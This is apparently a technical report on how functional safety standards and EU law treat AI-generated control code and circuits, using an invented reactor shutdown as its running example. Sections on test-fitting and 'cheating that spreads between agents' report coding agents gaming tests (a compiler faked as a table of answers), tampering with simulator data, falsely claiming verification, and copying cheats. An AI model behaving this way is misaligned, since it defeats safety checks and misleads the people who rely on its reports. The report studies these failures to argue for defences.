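Several critics have asked what justifies the number. Johnson, in a lecture slide, calls the reasoning circular because engineers use a recommended process when they cannot measure the failure rate of software, but it is unclear whether they can measure the success of the process either. "Circular" is a little unfair, since IEC does not cite the levels as proof that the process works. A more accurate criticism is that the argument lacks the data it needs.

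McDermid, a computer scientist at the University of York, examined how much evidence there is that risk varies with the level of rigour, and questioned some of the assumptions behind standards of this type. McDermid sees advantages in relying on evidence about the software itself rather than on a prescribed process. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, observe that developers justify software as fit for use mainly by appealing to the standards, supported by evidence such as test results. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, complains that standards derive the levels in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily, so people often apply it wrongly.

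One response is to stop treating the targets as predictions about software. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) holds that, since nobody can show that a software-based system has met the targets, their purpose is to define how rigorous the development must be. On this view, SIL 2 specifies how carefully programmers must work and implies nothing about how often their program will fail. This is honest, but the reactor's owner still needs a program that fails on no more than about 1 demand in 700 to keep the frequency of bursts tolerable, and a SIL 2 rating read this way can't show that the program meets that limit.

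In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, one contributor defends the scheme without claiming that anyone has measured the link. The contributor describes systematic capability as a non-numerical quality that rises as developers use more of the listed techniques, calls the general idea "sort of right", and gives the example of a team that thoroughly uses SPARK, a restricted programming language designed for rigorous analysis.

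Other authors would agree that having no failure rate for software is better than having a bad one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that statistical models of software make unwarranted assumptions and lead to overly optimistic failure rates. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and adds that trying to do so does not help uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. These are good arguments against inventing a failure rate for software, but they do not justify claiming that the software has met one.

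Ladkin (2005) reports that he, McDermid and two colleagues agreed in 2004 that good practice at the time left less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. Les Hatton had achieved about 0.24 defects per thousand executable lines by using a strict set of procedures for the C language. At these rates, a 3,000-line controller program would contain fewer than three defects with good practice and about 0.7 with Hatton's procedures.

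These figures support the belief that careful methods leave fewer mistakes, but they count defects and do not measure the probability of failure. The noise filter, which makes the shutdown fail on 2 percent of demands, counts as one defect, and so does a misspelt label on the operator's screen that may never hurt anyone. The figures also describe good practice as a whole and do not compare work at SIL 2 with work at SIL 3. It is reasonable to expect fewer dangerous mistakes from a team that specifies, reviews and tests more carefully, but much harder to believe that each level of the tables reduces dangerous failures by a factor of ten, and none of this evidence shows that it does.

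Even the more modest claim needs re-examining for AI-written code, because whether a technique still helps depends on how it worked for human-written code.

### Which evidence still counts when a model wrote the program

Coding standards carry over most easily to AI-generated code. They restrict constructs that are error-prone or hard to analyse. In the 1997 draft, for example, IEC highly recommends limiting pointers and recursion from SIL 3 upwards. These rules concern the text of the program, so a tool can check many of them without any information about who wrote it or how. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) examined code from five AI systems, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, for calculating a checksum, a value used to detect corrupted data. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, checked the results against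 a set of coding rules called MISRA C++.

Only the final code has to follow the rules, so someone can correct violations in an earlier version. Conformity prevents only certain kinds of mistake, so the noise filter could satisfy every rule and still contain others. CASS also expects adequate comments, which a model can write easily, but a person still has to judge whether they are true.

For traceability, CASS asks for a link from every software safety requirement to the system requirement behind it. At SIL 3 and 4, it also asks for links from the design to the module tests. A model can produce these links quickly. Because each link relates two existing texts, a reviewer can check it whether it was made before or after the code. In the 2025 draft, IEC has moved traceability into a new table of activities that span the whole software lifecycle.

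A model can make the links so complete that they hide a mistake. When engineers trace a program line by line, they sometimes find code that serves no requirement, and the noise filter might be an example. But a model that writes the missing documents from the finished code can add a requirement to suppress sudden changes in pressure. Every line then has a requirement behind it, so tracing the code would not expose the filter. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the new requirement with the hazard analysis, which describes how fast the pressure can rise.

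Assessors may also lose clues from the project's history. CASS tells them to look for and pursue requirements that the team found difficult to agree on or rewrote repeatedly. A specification that a model drafted in one go may have no such history, even if one of its requirements is badly wrong.

Staged refinement, in which a team develops the requirements into an architecture, then into module designs and finally into code, depends even more on timing. CASS calls for evidence that the requirements, the architecture and the validation plan were available before detailed design started. People who write a validation plan before the code exists cannot adapt it to what the code does. The team can also correct a mistake in the architecture before anyone has built on it.

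If a model writes the program first and then the documents that should have preceded it, they will probably agree closely. For example, the module design will describe a filter that discards sudden changes, and the reviewer will confirm that the code contains one. Verification has then compared the program only with a description derived from it. Backdating the documents would be fraud, but even with honest dates they cannot serve the purpose IEC intended.

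A team can still refine a design in stages when a model generates the code, but not if the model generates everything in one step. The team can have the model draft the requirements, let people correct and approve them, freeze that version, and only then ask the model for the next stage. An assessor can check the version control records to see whether the team did this, instead of taking its word for it.

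Design rationale includes assumptions about the world, such as "the pressure never changes by more than 1 bar between readings". Under CASS, the design method should be able to express such assumptions. A process engineer can check this one against plant data at any time, whoever wrote it down, and in the reactor's case would find it false. Asking a model to list the assumptions in its own program is therefore useful, although the list may be incomplete.

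Other statements explain how the design came about, including why the designer chose one solution and rejected another. They are of little use if someone writes them later to suit the result. People also revise their reasons in hindsight, but a colleague can question them about what they considered at the time. A model asked to explain finished code can produce a convincing explanation for a line whether it is right or wrong, so the reviewer should treat that explanation as a hypothesis to test.

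Being unable to question the code's author matters less in the strictest kind of review. CASS ranks reviews from least to most strict: a check by one peer, checks by several peers, a walk-through, and a formal inspection. The author takes an active part in a walk-through but gives only an introductory briefing in a formal inspection. A company that cannot question the author should therefore prefer a formal inspection, which depends mainly on what the reviewers can find in the text.

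Staff competence is the only item that a model cannot supply at all. CASS requires the project to name the people responsible for each role and to confirm that the people who wrote the requirements are those named in the plan. Each source file must also identify its author. An engineer can put their name to generated code and accept responsibility for it, but their training and experience are then only indirect evidence about the program, because they accepted it rather than wrote it. Test results for the model could partly fill this gap, as evidence about a design tool.

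The engineer's competence still matters, but for a different task. In the 1997 draft, IEC tells assessors to consider whether developers use methods, languages and tools they fully understand. A process engineer who has never written embedded C could use a model to produce a working gas detector program, but would fail this test even if the program were perfect. No document written afterwards can make up for that lack of understanding, though the company can have someone who knows the language review the program again.

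Annex C is least demanding at SIL 1 and 2, where R1 evidence can rest on a tester's sense of what is likely to go wrong, which testers have acquired mostly from human mistakes. Objective criteria at R2 and systematic reasoning at R3 depend less on who wrote the code, so an assessor of an AI-written program could reasonably ask for R2 evidence even at SC 2. For the reactor, this could mean using the hazard analysis, rather than the program, to list every way the pressure can rise, and then testing each one. The shutdown would fail the test for the fastest rise.

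## What faults AI-generated control software and circuits contain

Testers who use experience to guess where faults will be need to know whether models make mistakes in the same places as people. Suppose the reactor's shutdown must close the feed valve at an absolute pressure of 12 bar. If a model misreads the requirement and treats this figure as pressure above atmospheric, even otherwise flawless code will close the valve at a pressure about 1 bar too high. If the code uses the right limit but compares it with the reading from the previous cycle, the fault is a coding error. A model could also fit the code to the tests, so that the valve closes only at the exact pressures in the test file.

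Most studies of generated control code count misread requirements and coding errors together, because a wrong output doesn't show which of the two caused it. Code fitted to the tests is harder to count because it passes them.

### Controller code

Research on generated controller code often starts from two systems, LLM4PLC from 2024 and the later Agents4PLC. Both produce Structured Text, a Pascal-like language for programmable logic controllers. In LLM4PLC, an engineer guides a language model through repeated attempts, using error reports from a compiler and a model checker, which searches a program's possible states for violations of a stated property. Agents4PLC divides planning, coding, debugging and validation among several AI agents.

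Published success rates for AI systems that generate control programs are hard to compare because each system was tested on different tasks and with a different criterion for success. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested eight models on the same 301 tasks in September 2026. A controller works in repeated scans, and in each scan it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. The researchers ran each generated program and a reference program on the same inputs, and passed the generated program only if all its outputs matched the reference program's after every scan.

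GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models when each wrote programs directly from the specification. Of its 301 programs, 291 compiled and 254 passed. Across all eight models, 85 percent of programs compiled and 75 percent passed. An adapted version of LLM4PLC raised GPT-5.5's compilation rate to 99 percent but left its pass rate at 84 percent, and an adapted Agents4PLC improved the pass rate by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues had to leave out both systems' formal checks, so neither was tested in its complete form. The highest pass rate, 88 percent, came from GLM-5.2 with the researchers' own method, in which a model writes five programs and a set of tests, and the program that does best on those tests is selected.

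The models passed 87 percent of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49 percent of those whose reference program had more than 80.

For five of the models, a reviewer sorted the 157 programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for the reactor.

| Fault | Share of wrong programs | Possible effect on the reactor's shutdown |
|---|---|---|
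| Updating outputs | 27% | The command to close the valve goes out a scan late |
| Arithmetic or limits | 22% | The valve stays open when the pressure is exactly at the limit |
| Timing or order of calls | 16% | A delay timer uses the pressure from the previous scan |
| Reset or priority | 10% | The reset button reopens the valve while the pressure is still high |
| Keeping stored values | 9% | The valve reopens as soon as the pressure dips |
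| Detecting a change in a signal | 8% | A button that someone holds down counts as a new press on every scan |
| Starting values | 6% | The valve opens when the controller restarts |
| Rounding | 2% | The valve closes slightly above the limit |

An experienced controller engineer would recognise all of these faults. Most are ordinary coding errors, and checks designed for human programmers should catch many of them if testers check the outputs at the right moment. For example, GPT-4o wrote a shift register, which should move four stored values along one place at each signal. It assigned the values in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote all four. A later reset cleared the register, so the final outputs were correct. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 wrong programs, and comparing outputs every fifth scan would have missed 34. On the blade machine, a tester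 who checks only that the blade has stopped at the end could miss a brake that briefly releases before then.

Matching a reference program does not show what the equipment would do. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to a simulated plant with devices such as grippers, conveyors and lifts. A program succeeded if the plant reached the required state in time and by the required steps. Breaches of safety constraints, such as moving a device without its interlock, were recorded separately. In 100 tasks under 473 sets of conditions, the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of easy cases and 25 percent of hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Doubling the deadline raised its overall success rate only from 63 to 64 percent, so most of the failing programs were stuck or wrong rather than slow.

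GPT-5.5's programs breached a safety constraint in about 17 percent of runs, and sixteen of those runs still completed the task. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly one in ten successful runs included a breach, which a tester who checked only for task completion would have missed. The reactor's shutdown is more like the easy tasks, where GPT-5.5 breached a constraint in fewer than 2 percent of runs. These figures come from simulation, and Kim and colleagues have not compared their plant model with measurements from physical equipment.

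They also describe a program from Agents4PLC that was based on a misread requirement. A gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor would then confirm that the receiver had it. The program waited for this confirmation before opening the gripper, so the gripper stayed closed for the whole run. The program had passed its formal check because Agents4PLC had also generated the properties to check, and these contained the same misreading.

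In this study, GPT-5.5 did no better with LLM4PLC or Agents4PLC than alone, even though both systems included formal checks. The checks timed out on more than 60 of the 100 tasks for each system, so the result provides little evidence about whether formal checks help when they finish.

### Embedded code and MISRA rules

The evidence on embedded code is thinner. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* checked generated checksum code and tested whether the models could repair their own violations of MISRA C++. Each model received its code, the number and text of the broken rule, and an instruction to fix every violation. One rule forbids automatic conversions between signed and unsigned integers. Such a conversion can turn a gas reading of 200 into −56, which a detector might treat as no gas. ChatGPT fixed all its violations of this rule and Gemini about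 half, while Meta AI identified only 4 of 21. Another rule requires programmers to declare a variable constant if its value never changes, and Microsoft Copilot fixed 1 of its 7 violations.

The study tested models from the first half of 2025, and current ones may well do better. The number of violations is also a poor measure of danger, because a missing constant marker, for example, rarely causes harm. The study did not cover MISRA's separate rules for C, and none of these studies gives a fault rate for generated C on small processors.

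### Circuits

In C or Python, statements run one after another, whereas a hardware description represents signals that change in parallel. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) identifies this parallelism as a key difficulty for language models. GPT-4o's shift register had the reverse problem. Its assignments were in the wrong order for a controller, but the same order can be correct in Verilog, where all four registers can update on the same clock signal. Code that follows the conventions of the wrong language can look normal to a reviewer.

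Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchLS*, tested eight older models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 420 Verilog designs. Each model described a design in words and then rebuilt it from its own description. A rebuilt design counted as correct only if a formal tool proved that it behaved like the original for every possible input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, rebuilding 23 percent of the designs correctly. It had scored 80 percent on VerilogEval, an older benchmark in which models write circuits from human specifications and designs average 16 lines. The researchers also gave the models 108 real bug reports and the faulty code. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, repaired 12 percent of the bugs.

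Apart from code that did not compile, 63 to 76 percent of failures were errors in control, such as a missing state, or in the datapath, such as wrong arithmetic or a signal with too few bits. In one design, a missing block had to detect overflow (a result too large for its storage) in both addition and subtraction, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the textbook formula for addition, which fails for subtraction. In another, GPT-4o had to change a single "+2" to "+1" in a processor's memory protection, but it changed every "+2" in the file.

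*EstRTL* (2026) analysed the errors that four older models made on 156 VerilogEval tasks and judged that, on average, 49 percent were obvious and highly improbable for a human hardware engineer. Most involved only one or two lines. The study had no human designs for comparison, so this figure is an expert opinion about what engineers would do. If it is roughly right, a checklist of typical human mistakes would miss many of the models' errors, although a reviewer who reads every line should notice the obvious ones. The less obvious errors are a greater concern for an assessor because a reviewer could more easily miss them.

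Scores like these also depend on the tests being correct. *GateTruth* (2026) audits hardware benchmarks with mutation testing, which adds small deliberate faults to a correct design to see whether the tests detect them. One reference design, for a divider, failed its own tests with no faults added, so either the design or the test is wrong. If the test is wrong, an agent can pass it only by building a faulty divider.

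### Code fitted to the tests

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by giving coding agents 30 large programs to build, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that exercised each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the same features, as the specification required. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

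Nearly all the finished programs passed almost every visible test, but Claude Code's average score on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower. The most blatant case was a C compiler, a program that translates C into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted the table as its own compiler. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the attempts discarded that compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

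Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. That is too broad, because deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they read. A more typical failure was a database that handled each kind of query correctly but could not combine them. It passed every visible test and 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that this failure was not deliberate, and an engineer who worked through the tests one at a time could produce the same database. The same kind of fault would still be dangerous in a safety program. The reactor's controller might handle high pressure and an operator's reset correctly when they happen separately, but fail when the pressure rises during a reset.

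When the agents also had visible tests that combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points.

Circuit designers face the same problem when an agent sees the test results after every attempt and adjusts the design to fit them. According to *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), existing benchmarks for hardware agents generally cannot detect this. Agents can also tamper with the test setup. During the preparation of *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), reviewers found agents trying to change temperature coefficients in the process design kit, the data a simulator uses to model a manufacturer's components. With altered coefficients, a circuit could appear stable in a simulation of a hot cabinet while the physical chip drifted.

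An undeserved pass may also result from a weak check. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes two cases that it classes as failures of the checker. In one, an agent put seven new tests in the wrong file, and the automatic check passed them anyway. In the other, an agent had retrieved only the opening words of a web page, but said that the page confirmed its answer and added, "I've got everything verified now." A safety project that lets an agent fill in verification records should therefore keep each tool's original output with the record, so that an assessor can see whether the check took place.

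### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have several agents work on one program. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one of them cheats. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code to pass the faulty test.

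| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| In a team, after seeing only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

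The reviewer approved only 1 cheat in 172, but the other agents could still see the rejected code, and many copied it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation, at 70 percent compared with 32 percent for those that had not. This difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

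These rates do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating would start in an ordinary project.

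A third of the agents in teams cheated before they had seen another agent do it, and the reason should concern safety engineers most. Vaid traced this cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

Validation plans under IEC 61508 contain sentences of this kind because they set the pass criteria in advance. A team can write the plan before detailed design, as CASS expects, without showing the test inputs and expected results to the model that writes the program.

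### Neither an honest mistake nor an attack

Fitting code to the tests introduces a systematic fault, but testing gives weaker evidence about such code than about code written to meet the specification. An engineer who misunderstands a pressure limit makes that mistake without regard to what will be tested, so passing a varied set of tests is some reason to trust the program on other inputs. But when a model has adjusted a program until it passes every visible test, the remaining faults are mostly in behaviour those tests do not cover.

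Edition 2 deals with malicious action separately. Analysts must consider foreseeable malicious or unauthorised acts in the hazard analysis, and other standards cover security in detail. Typical security measures keep intruders out and detect changes to an approved program. They don't protect against a fault that an AI model wrote into the program, because the model was authorised to write it and the approved version already contains the fault. Such a fault can also arise without malicious intent.

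People have also written code to pass a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software cut emissions properly only when it detected a laboratory test. That took a decision to deceive, and people who make such decisions risk their careers and sometimes prison. Those risks give an engineer who signs for a safety program reasons to be honest that a model lacks.

None of the techniques in the 1997 coding table is aimed at this behaviour, although a reviewer would surely notice a compiler that consisted of a table of answers. *Agentic Hardware Design* proposes more direct checks, such as hidden tests with random inputs, a separate reference model, or a formal comparison with one. For the reactor, a tester could generate new pressure curves after the program is frozen. The AI model should also be unable to edit the tests or the simulator.

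### Failure rates and human teams

None of these studies measured how often a generated program fails to perform a safety function in service. Chen and colleagues report the share of programs that gave at least one wrong output, but the reactor's owner needs to know the share of demands on which one particular program will fail. A program that failed their comparison might fail on every demand or on one in a million. They also scored the programs before the reviews and tests that SC 2 requires. Those checks would remove many of the faults, but none of the studies counted how many would remain.

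None of them compared models with human teams working to SIL 2 or above, either. Engineers' first drafts also fail tests, so GPT-5.5's pass rate of 84 percent is not evidence that it is worse than they are. Researchers could make a fair comparison by giving experienced teams the same specifications, letting half the teams use a model, and putting all the programs through the same SIL 2 process. They could then test the approved programs for dangerous faults far more extensively than is practical in a normal project. If good practice leaves as few defects as Ladkin and colleagues estimated, the researchers would need a great deal of code to distinguish a real difference between the two groups from chance.

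## How standards and EU law classify AI used in design

An assessor has to know which rules apply to the reactor's shutdown program before judging the evidence. IEC 61508 contains very little about AI, and most of the current vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published on 8 January 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

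TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements that a project could conform to or break. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI in equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI that helps to design and develop safety functions. These correspond to the three places for AI in the blade machine.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI by usage level and by technology class. The usage level describes where developers use the AI and what it can affect. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

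| Usage level | Where developers use AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A camera and neural network stop the blade |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, where it cannot make those decisions automatically | A model diagnoses a worn pressure sensor |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model writes the reactor's shutdown program |
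| B2 | Only during development, for a function that cannot make automatic decisions | A model writes a pressure display, and an operator decides whether to shut down |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A learned controller sets the blade's speed |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of sufficient separation | A model predicts the factory's electricity use on a separate computer |

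The technology class describes how well existing functional safety standards cover the AI. Developers can build and review class I technology under those standards. The standards are not enough for class II, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. The standards are not enough for class III either, and no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently.

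One component can contain elements of different classes. In a neural network, for example, the C++ libraries that do the arithmetic can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. TR 5469 combines levels and classes in a table, which it offers as an example of a classification:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements suited to the level | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
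| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the table covers only AI that learns during development. The reactor's program never learns, so this limit does not affect it.

The table does not include the safety integrity level. For a class III model at level B1, the result is the same whether the function needs SIL 1 or SIL 4. TR 5469 sets no SIL limit for generated code, such as accepting it up to SIL 2 but not above.

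### Where the shutdown program belongs

The shutdown program is at level B1 because the finished function closes the valve without human confirmation. It stays at B1 even if an engineer approves every line of the code, because the wording of TR 5469 separates B1 from B2 by what the finished function can do. The table gives both levels the same entries, so the choice between them makes little difference.

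The class is much harder to determine. This project involves a language model with billions of parameters and a short program that the model wrote. TR 5469 assigns the class to "AI technology", which it defines as technology used to implement an AI model. That definition fits the language model well, but the plant will rely on the program, which the definition fits badly.

If the class describes the language model, the model is probably class III, because nobody developed it under IEC 61508 and nobody can trace its parameters to requirements. The table then lists no suitable methods, and the owner could not use the program at any SIL, however thoroughly people had checked it. The same would hold for a model that drafted a single test case, because that is also AI used only during development. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this. Their wording describes what was known when TR 5469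 appeared, so better methods could move a model from class III to class II.

If the class describes the program, the program could be class I because it is ordinary controller logic, and the existing requirements for SC 2 would apply. A passage in the Bureau of Indian Standards text on AI models whose parameters are derived from data by machine learning supports this approach. Under that passage, people can follow the existing lifecycle and treat such a model as class I if they analyse and verify the parameters afterwards and apply validated engineering knowledge. An origin in machine learning therefore does not rule out class I if people can understand the result.

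A shutdown program is easier to understand than the parameters of most AI models. TR 5469 lists several problems in verifying AI, including the lack of a specification written in advance, behaviour that testers cannot separate into parts, and drift over time. A shutdown program need not have these problems, because the requirement to close the valve at 12 bar can be specified in advance, testers can examine each module separately, and engineers freeze the code before use.

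Reviewers can also trace how the program reaches each decision. TR 5469 counts this as an advantage of software without AI and attributes it to engineers encoding their knowledge and intentions through a logical process. Because AI wrote this program, however, the trace may lead to a line that no engineer intended, such as the dangerous noise filter.

The program can be classed as class I only if developers can apply existing standards to its development as well as its review. A team that refined the design in stages therefore has a much better claim to class I than one whose model wrote the code first and the documents afterwards.

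Class II is perhaps the most useful classification for this case. The project would apply IEC 61508 to the program as usual and add measures against the ways models go wrong, such as hidden tests or a formal comparison with a reference design. But TR 5469 gives little help in choosing these measures, because most of its advice on additional methods concerns learned components, including how to select training data, detect changed conditions and supervise a running model. A team with an AI-written program would have to draw up its own list of measures and persuade the assessor that they are sufficient.

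*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the British engineering institution IET, describes a similar gap. It argues that the techniques for building AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so developers need alternative safety arguments. The gap is narrower for the shutdown program, because it is a conventional program and can still undergo conventional tests. The guide also recommends configuration management (controlled records of versions and changes) for AI application tools. On the reactor project, this would mean recording which model wrote the program and what instructions it received.

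### The entry on AI in Edition 2

Edition 2 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in Table A.2 of Part 3, which covers software architecture. IEC rates the technique as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards, as it did in the 1997 draft. Part 7 describes it as a way for a running system to forecast and correct faults. For example, a shutdown controller could use AI to reconstruct a missing pressure reading.

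The entry therefore does not cover models that write code. It also does not ban learned components in general, because a neural network that recognises a hand near the blade is not correcting a fault. According to TR 5469, IEC was reviewing the entry for future editions in line with the work of the international committee on AI.

The same table also lists "Automatic software generation", which is closer to the subject. TR 5469 calls it a basic principle of software development that is also appropriate for AI elements. The entry allows developers to generate the software that carries an AI model, but it doesn't approve an AI model as the generator. A conventional generator translates a precise diagram into code by fixed rules, so developers can check those rules once and reuse the result. A language model usually starts from ordinary prose and has to fill in whatever the prose leaves out.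 The entry therefore doesn't justify a company's use of AI-written code, even though that could also be called automatic software generation.

### What the Edition 3 drafts put in scope

For Edition 3, IEC decided to limit the AI material in Part 3 to references in the scope clause to guidance elsewhere. The 2025 drafts of Parts 1 and 3 both use the three classes from TR 5469, under the name "software technology class", but differ on what is in scope.

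| | Draft of Part 1 | Draft of Part 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | In scope | In scope |
| Class II | In scope, together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In scope, with no such condition in the clause |
| Class III | Absent from the clause | In scope |
| Where Part 4 defines the classes | Clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 | Clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16 |

Class III appears only in a note in the draft of Part 1. Engineers can apply the concept of a safety integrity level to the hardware that runs class III software, which makes sense because a processor wears out the same way whatever program it runs. The draft of Part 3 lists classes II and III together and refers to TS 22440 only in a note, for further details.

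This looks like a drafting mistake. The clause numbers that Part 1 cites from Part 4 are probably one too high, because the contents of the Part 4 draft list clause 3.2.17 as a term about checking a tool's output. This suggests that IEC had not finished aligning the texts. Part 3's inclusion of class III would also be of little practical use if Ladkin's contacts on the project are right that a deep neural network in a safety function cannot satisfy it.

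The difference could still matter for the reactor's program. The draft of Part 3 defines safety-related software to include software "used to develop a safety-related system" as well as the software in that system. On this definition, the language model that wrote the shutdown program is safety-related software, and so is the compiler. If the model also counts as class III, Part 3 includes it but the scope clause of Part 1 does not. A supplier could then cite Part 3 to argue that the model only has to meet the requirements for support tools, and an assessor could cite Part 1 to answer that the standard does not cover the model at all.

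The supplier has the better argument, because both drafts were supposed to form one standard and Part 3 deals with support tools in separate items of its scope. That suggests IEC meant the classes mainly for algorithms that carry out a safety function, and left tools to the rules for tools. Part 1 could settle the matter with one sentence stating whether a tool's class affects the class of its output.

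It will not be clear until publication whether the final text contains such a sentence. The entry for the final text of Part 1 in IEC (2026) does not quote the clause. The list of main changes in Part 3, whose vote also closed on 13 November, does not mention AI but includes new requirements for off-line support tools in Annex H (IEC, 2026). These requirements are likely to affect users of code-writing models far more than the scope clause does.

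### ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is to supply the additional requirements for class II. It is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike TR 5469, a technical specification can contain requirements, but it is provisional, and standards bodies use it while a subject is still developing. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing TS 22440.

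ISO/IEC registered the part with the requirements as a project on 6 May 2024. The part with the examples had reached the committee draft stage by spring 2026. Voting and comments on that draft closed on 10 April according to IEC, and on 11 April according to ISO/IEC. Committee members normally have comments to resolve after that stage, so Edition 3 may appear before the full set of documents that its draft relies on for class II.

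TS 22440 explicitly covers AI as a design tool. In *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, the abstract of the requirements part includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". TR 5469 had only "design and develop". Adding "verify" extends the scope to models that write tests or review code. Fraunhofer's researchers hope to use AI similarly in their safety analyses. The examples part of TS 22440 has the same scope as the requirements part.

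It is less clear how much of the TS 22440 series will cover these uses. BSI describes the series as a guide for professionals who integrate AI into safety functions, and the risks BSI mentions, such as unpredictable behaviour in complex situations, arise mainly in learned components. If few of the requirements address AI-generated code, an assessor who treats the shutdown program as class II will formally have to apply TS 22440 but will find few provisions that fit.

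### The Machinery Regulation

EU law, by contrast, sets out what a manufacturer must do before selling a product. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must show that their machinery meets the Regulation's health and safety requirements, and for most products they can carry out the assessment themselves.

Part A of Annex I lists six categories for which manufacturers must always involve a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state for this work. Two of the six concern machine learning. The first is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The second is machinery with such systems built in, if the systems have not been sold separately. For that machinery, the notified body has to assess only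 the learned system, and the manufacturer can assess the rest, such as the frame and the motor.

Lawyers can argue about whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale. The camera on the blade machine might be such a case. The term clearly does not cover the AI-written interlock program, which neither evolves nor uses machine learning to stop the blade.

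Using AI to generate a design could still indirectly make assessment by a notified body necessary. Part B of the annex lists other products, including logic units that ensure safety functions, such as safety controllers. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, and these cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are those the EU recognises as a way to meet its requirements. If a supplier had a model write the firmware for a safety controller and could not show that development followed the software lifecycle in the harmonised standard, the supplier would need a notified body. The same would apply if the supplier's engineers had written the firmware without following the lifecycle.

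The manufacturer also remains responsible for the result, even if a model introduced an error. Under the regulation, errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, such as the blade continuing to turn under an open cover.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines a safety component more broadly. Its definition includes any component that fulfils a safety function for a product or an AI system, and any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The learned controller that sets the blade's speed has no safety function, but it could meet the definition if running the blade too fast would endanger someone.

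Meeting the definition does not by itself make an AI system high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties for products on sale. Under Article 6(1) as adopted in 2024, the system must also be a product covered by listed EU laws, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require an outside assessment of the product. The 2024 list includes the laws on machinery, lifts and pressure equipment, so Article 6(1) could affect learned components on both the blade machine and the reactor.

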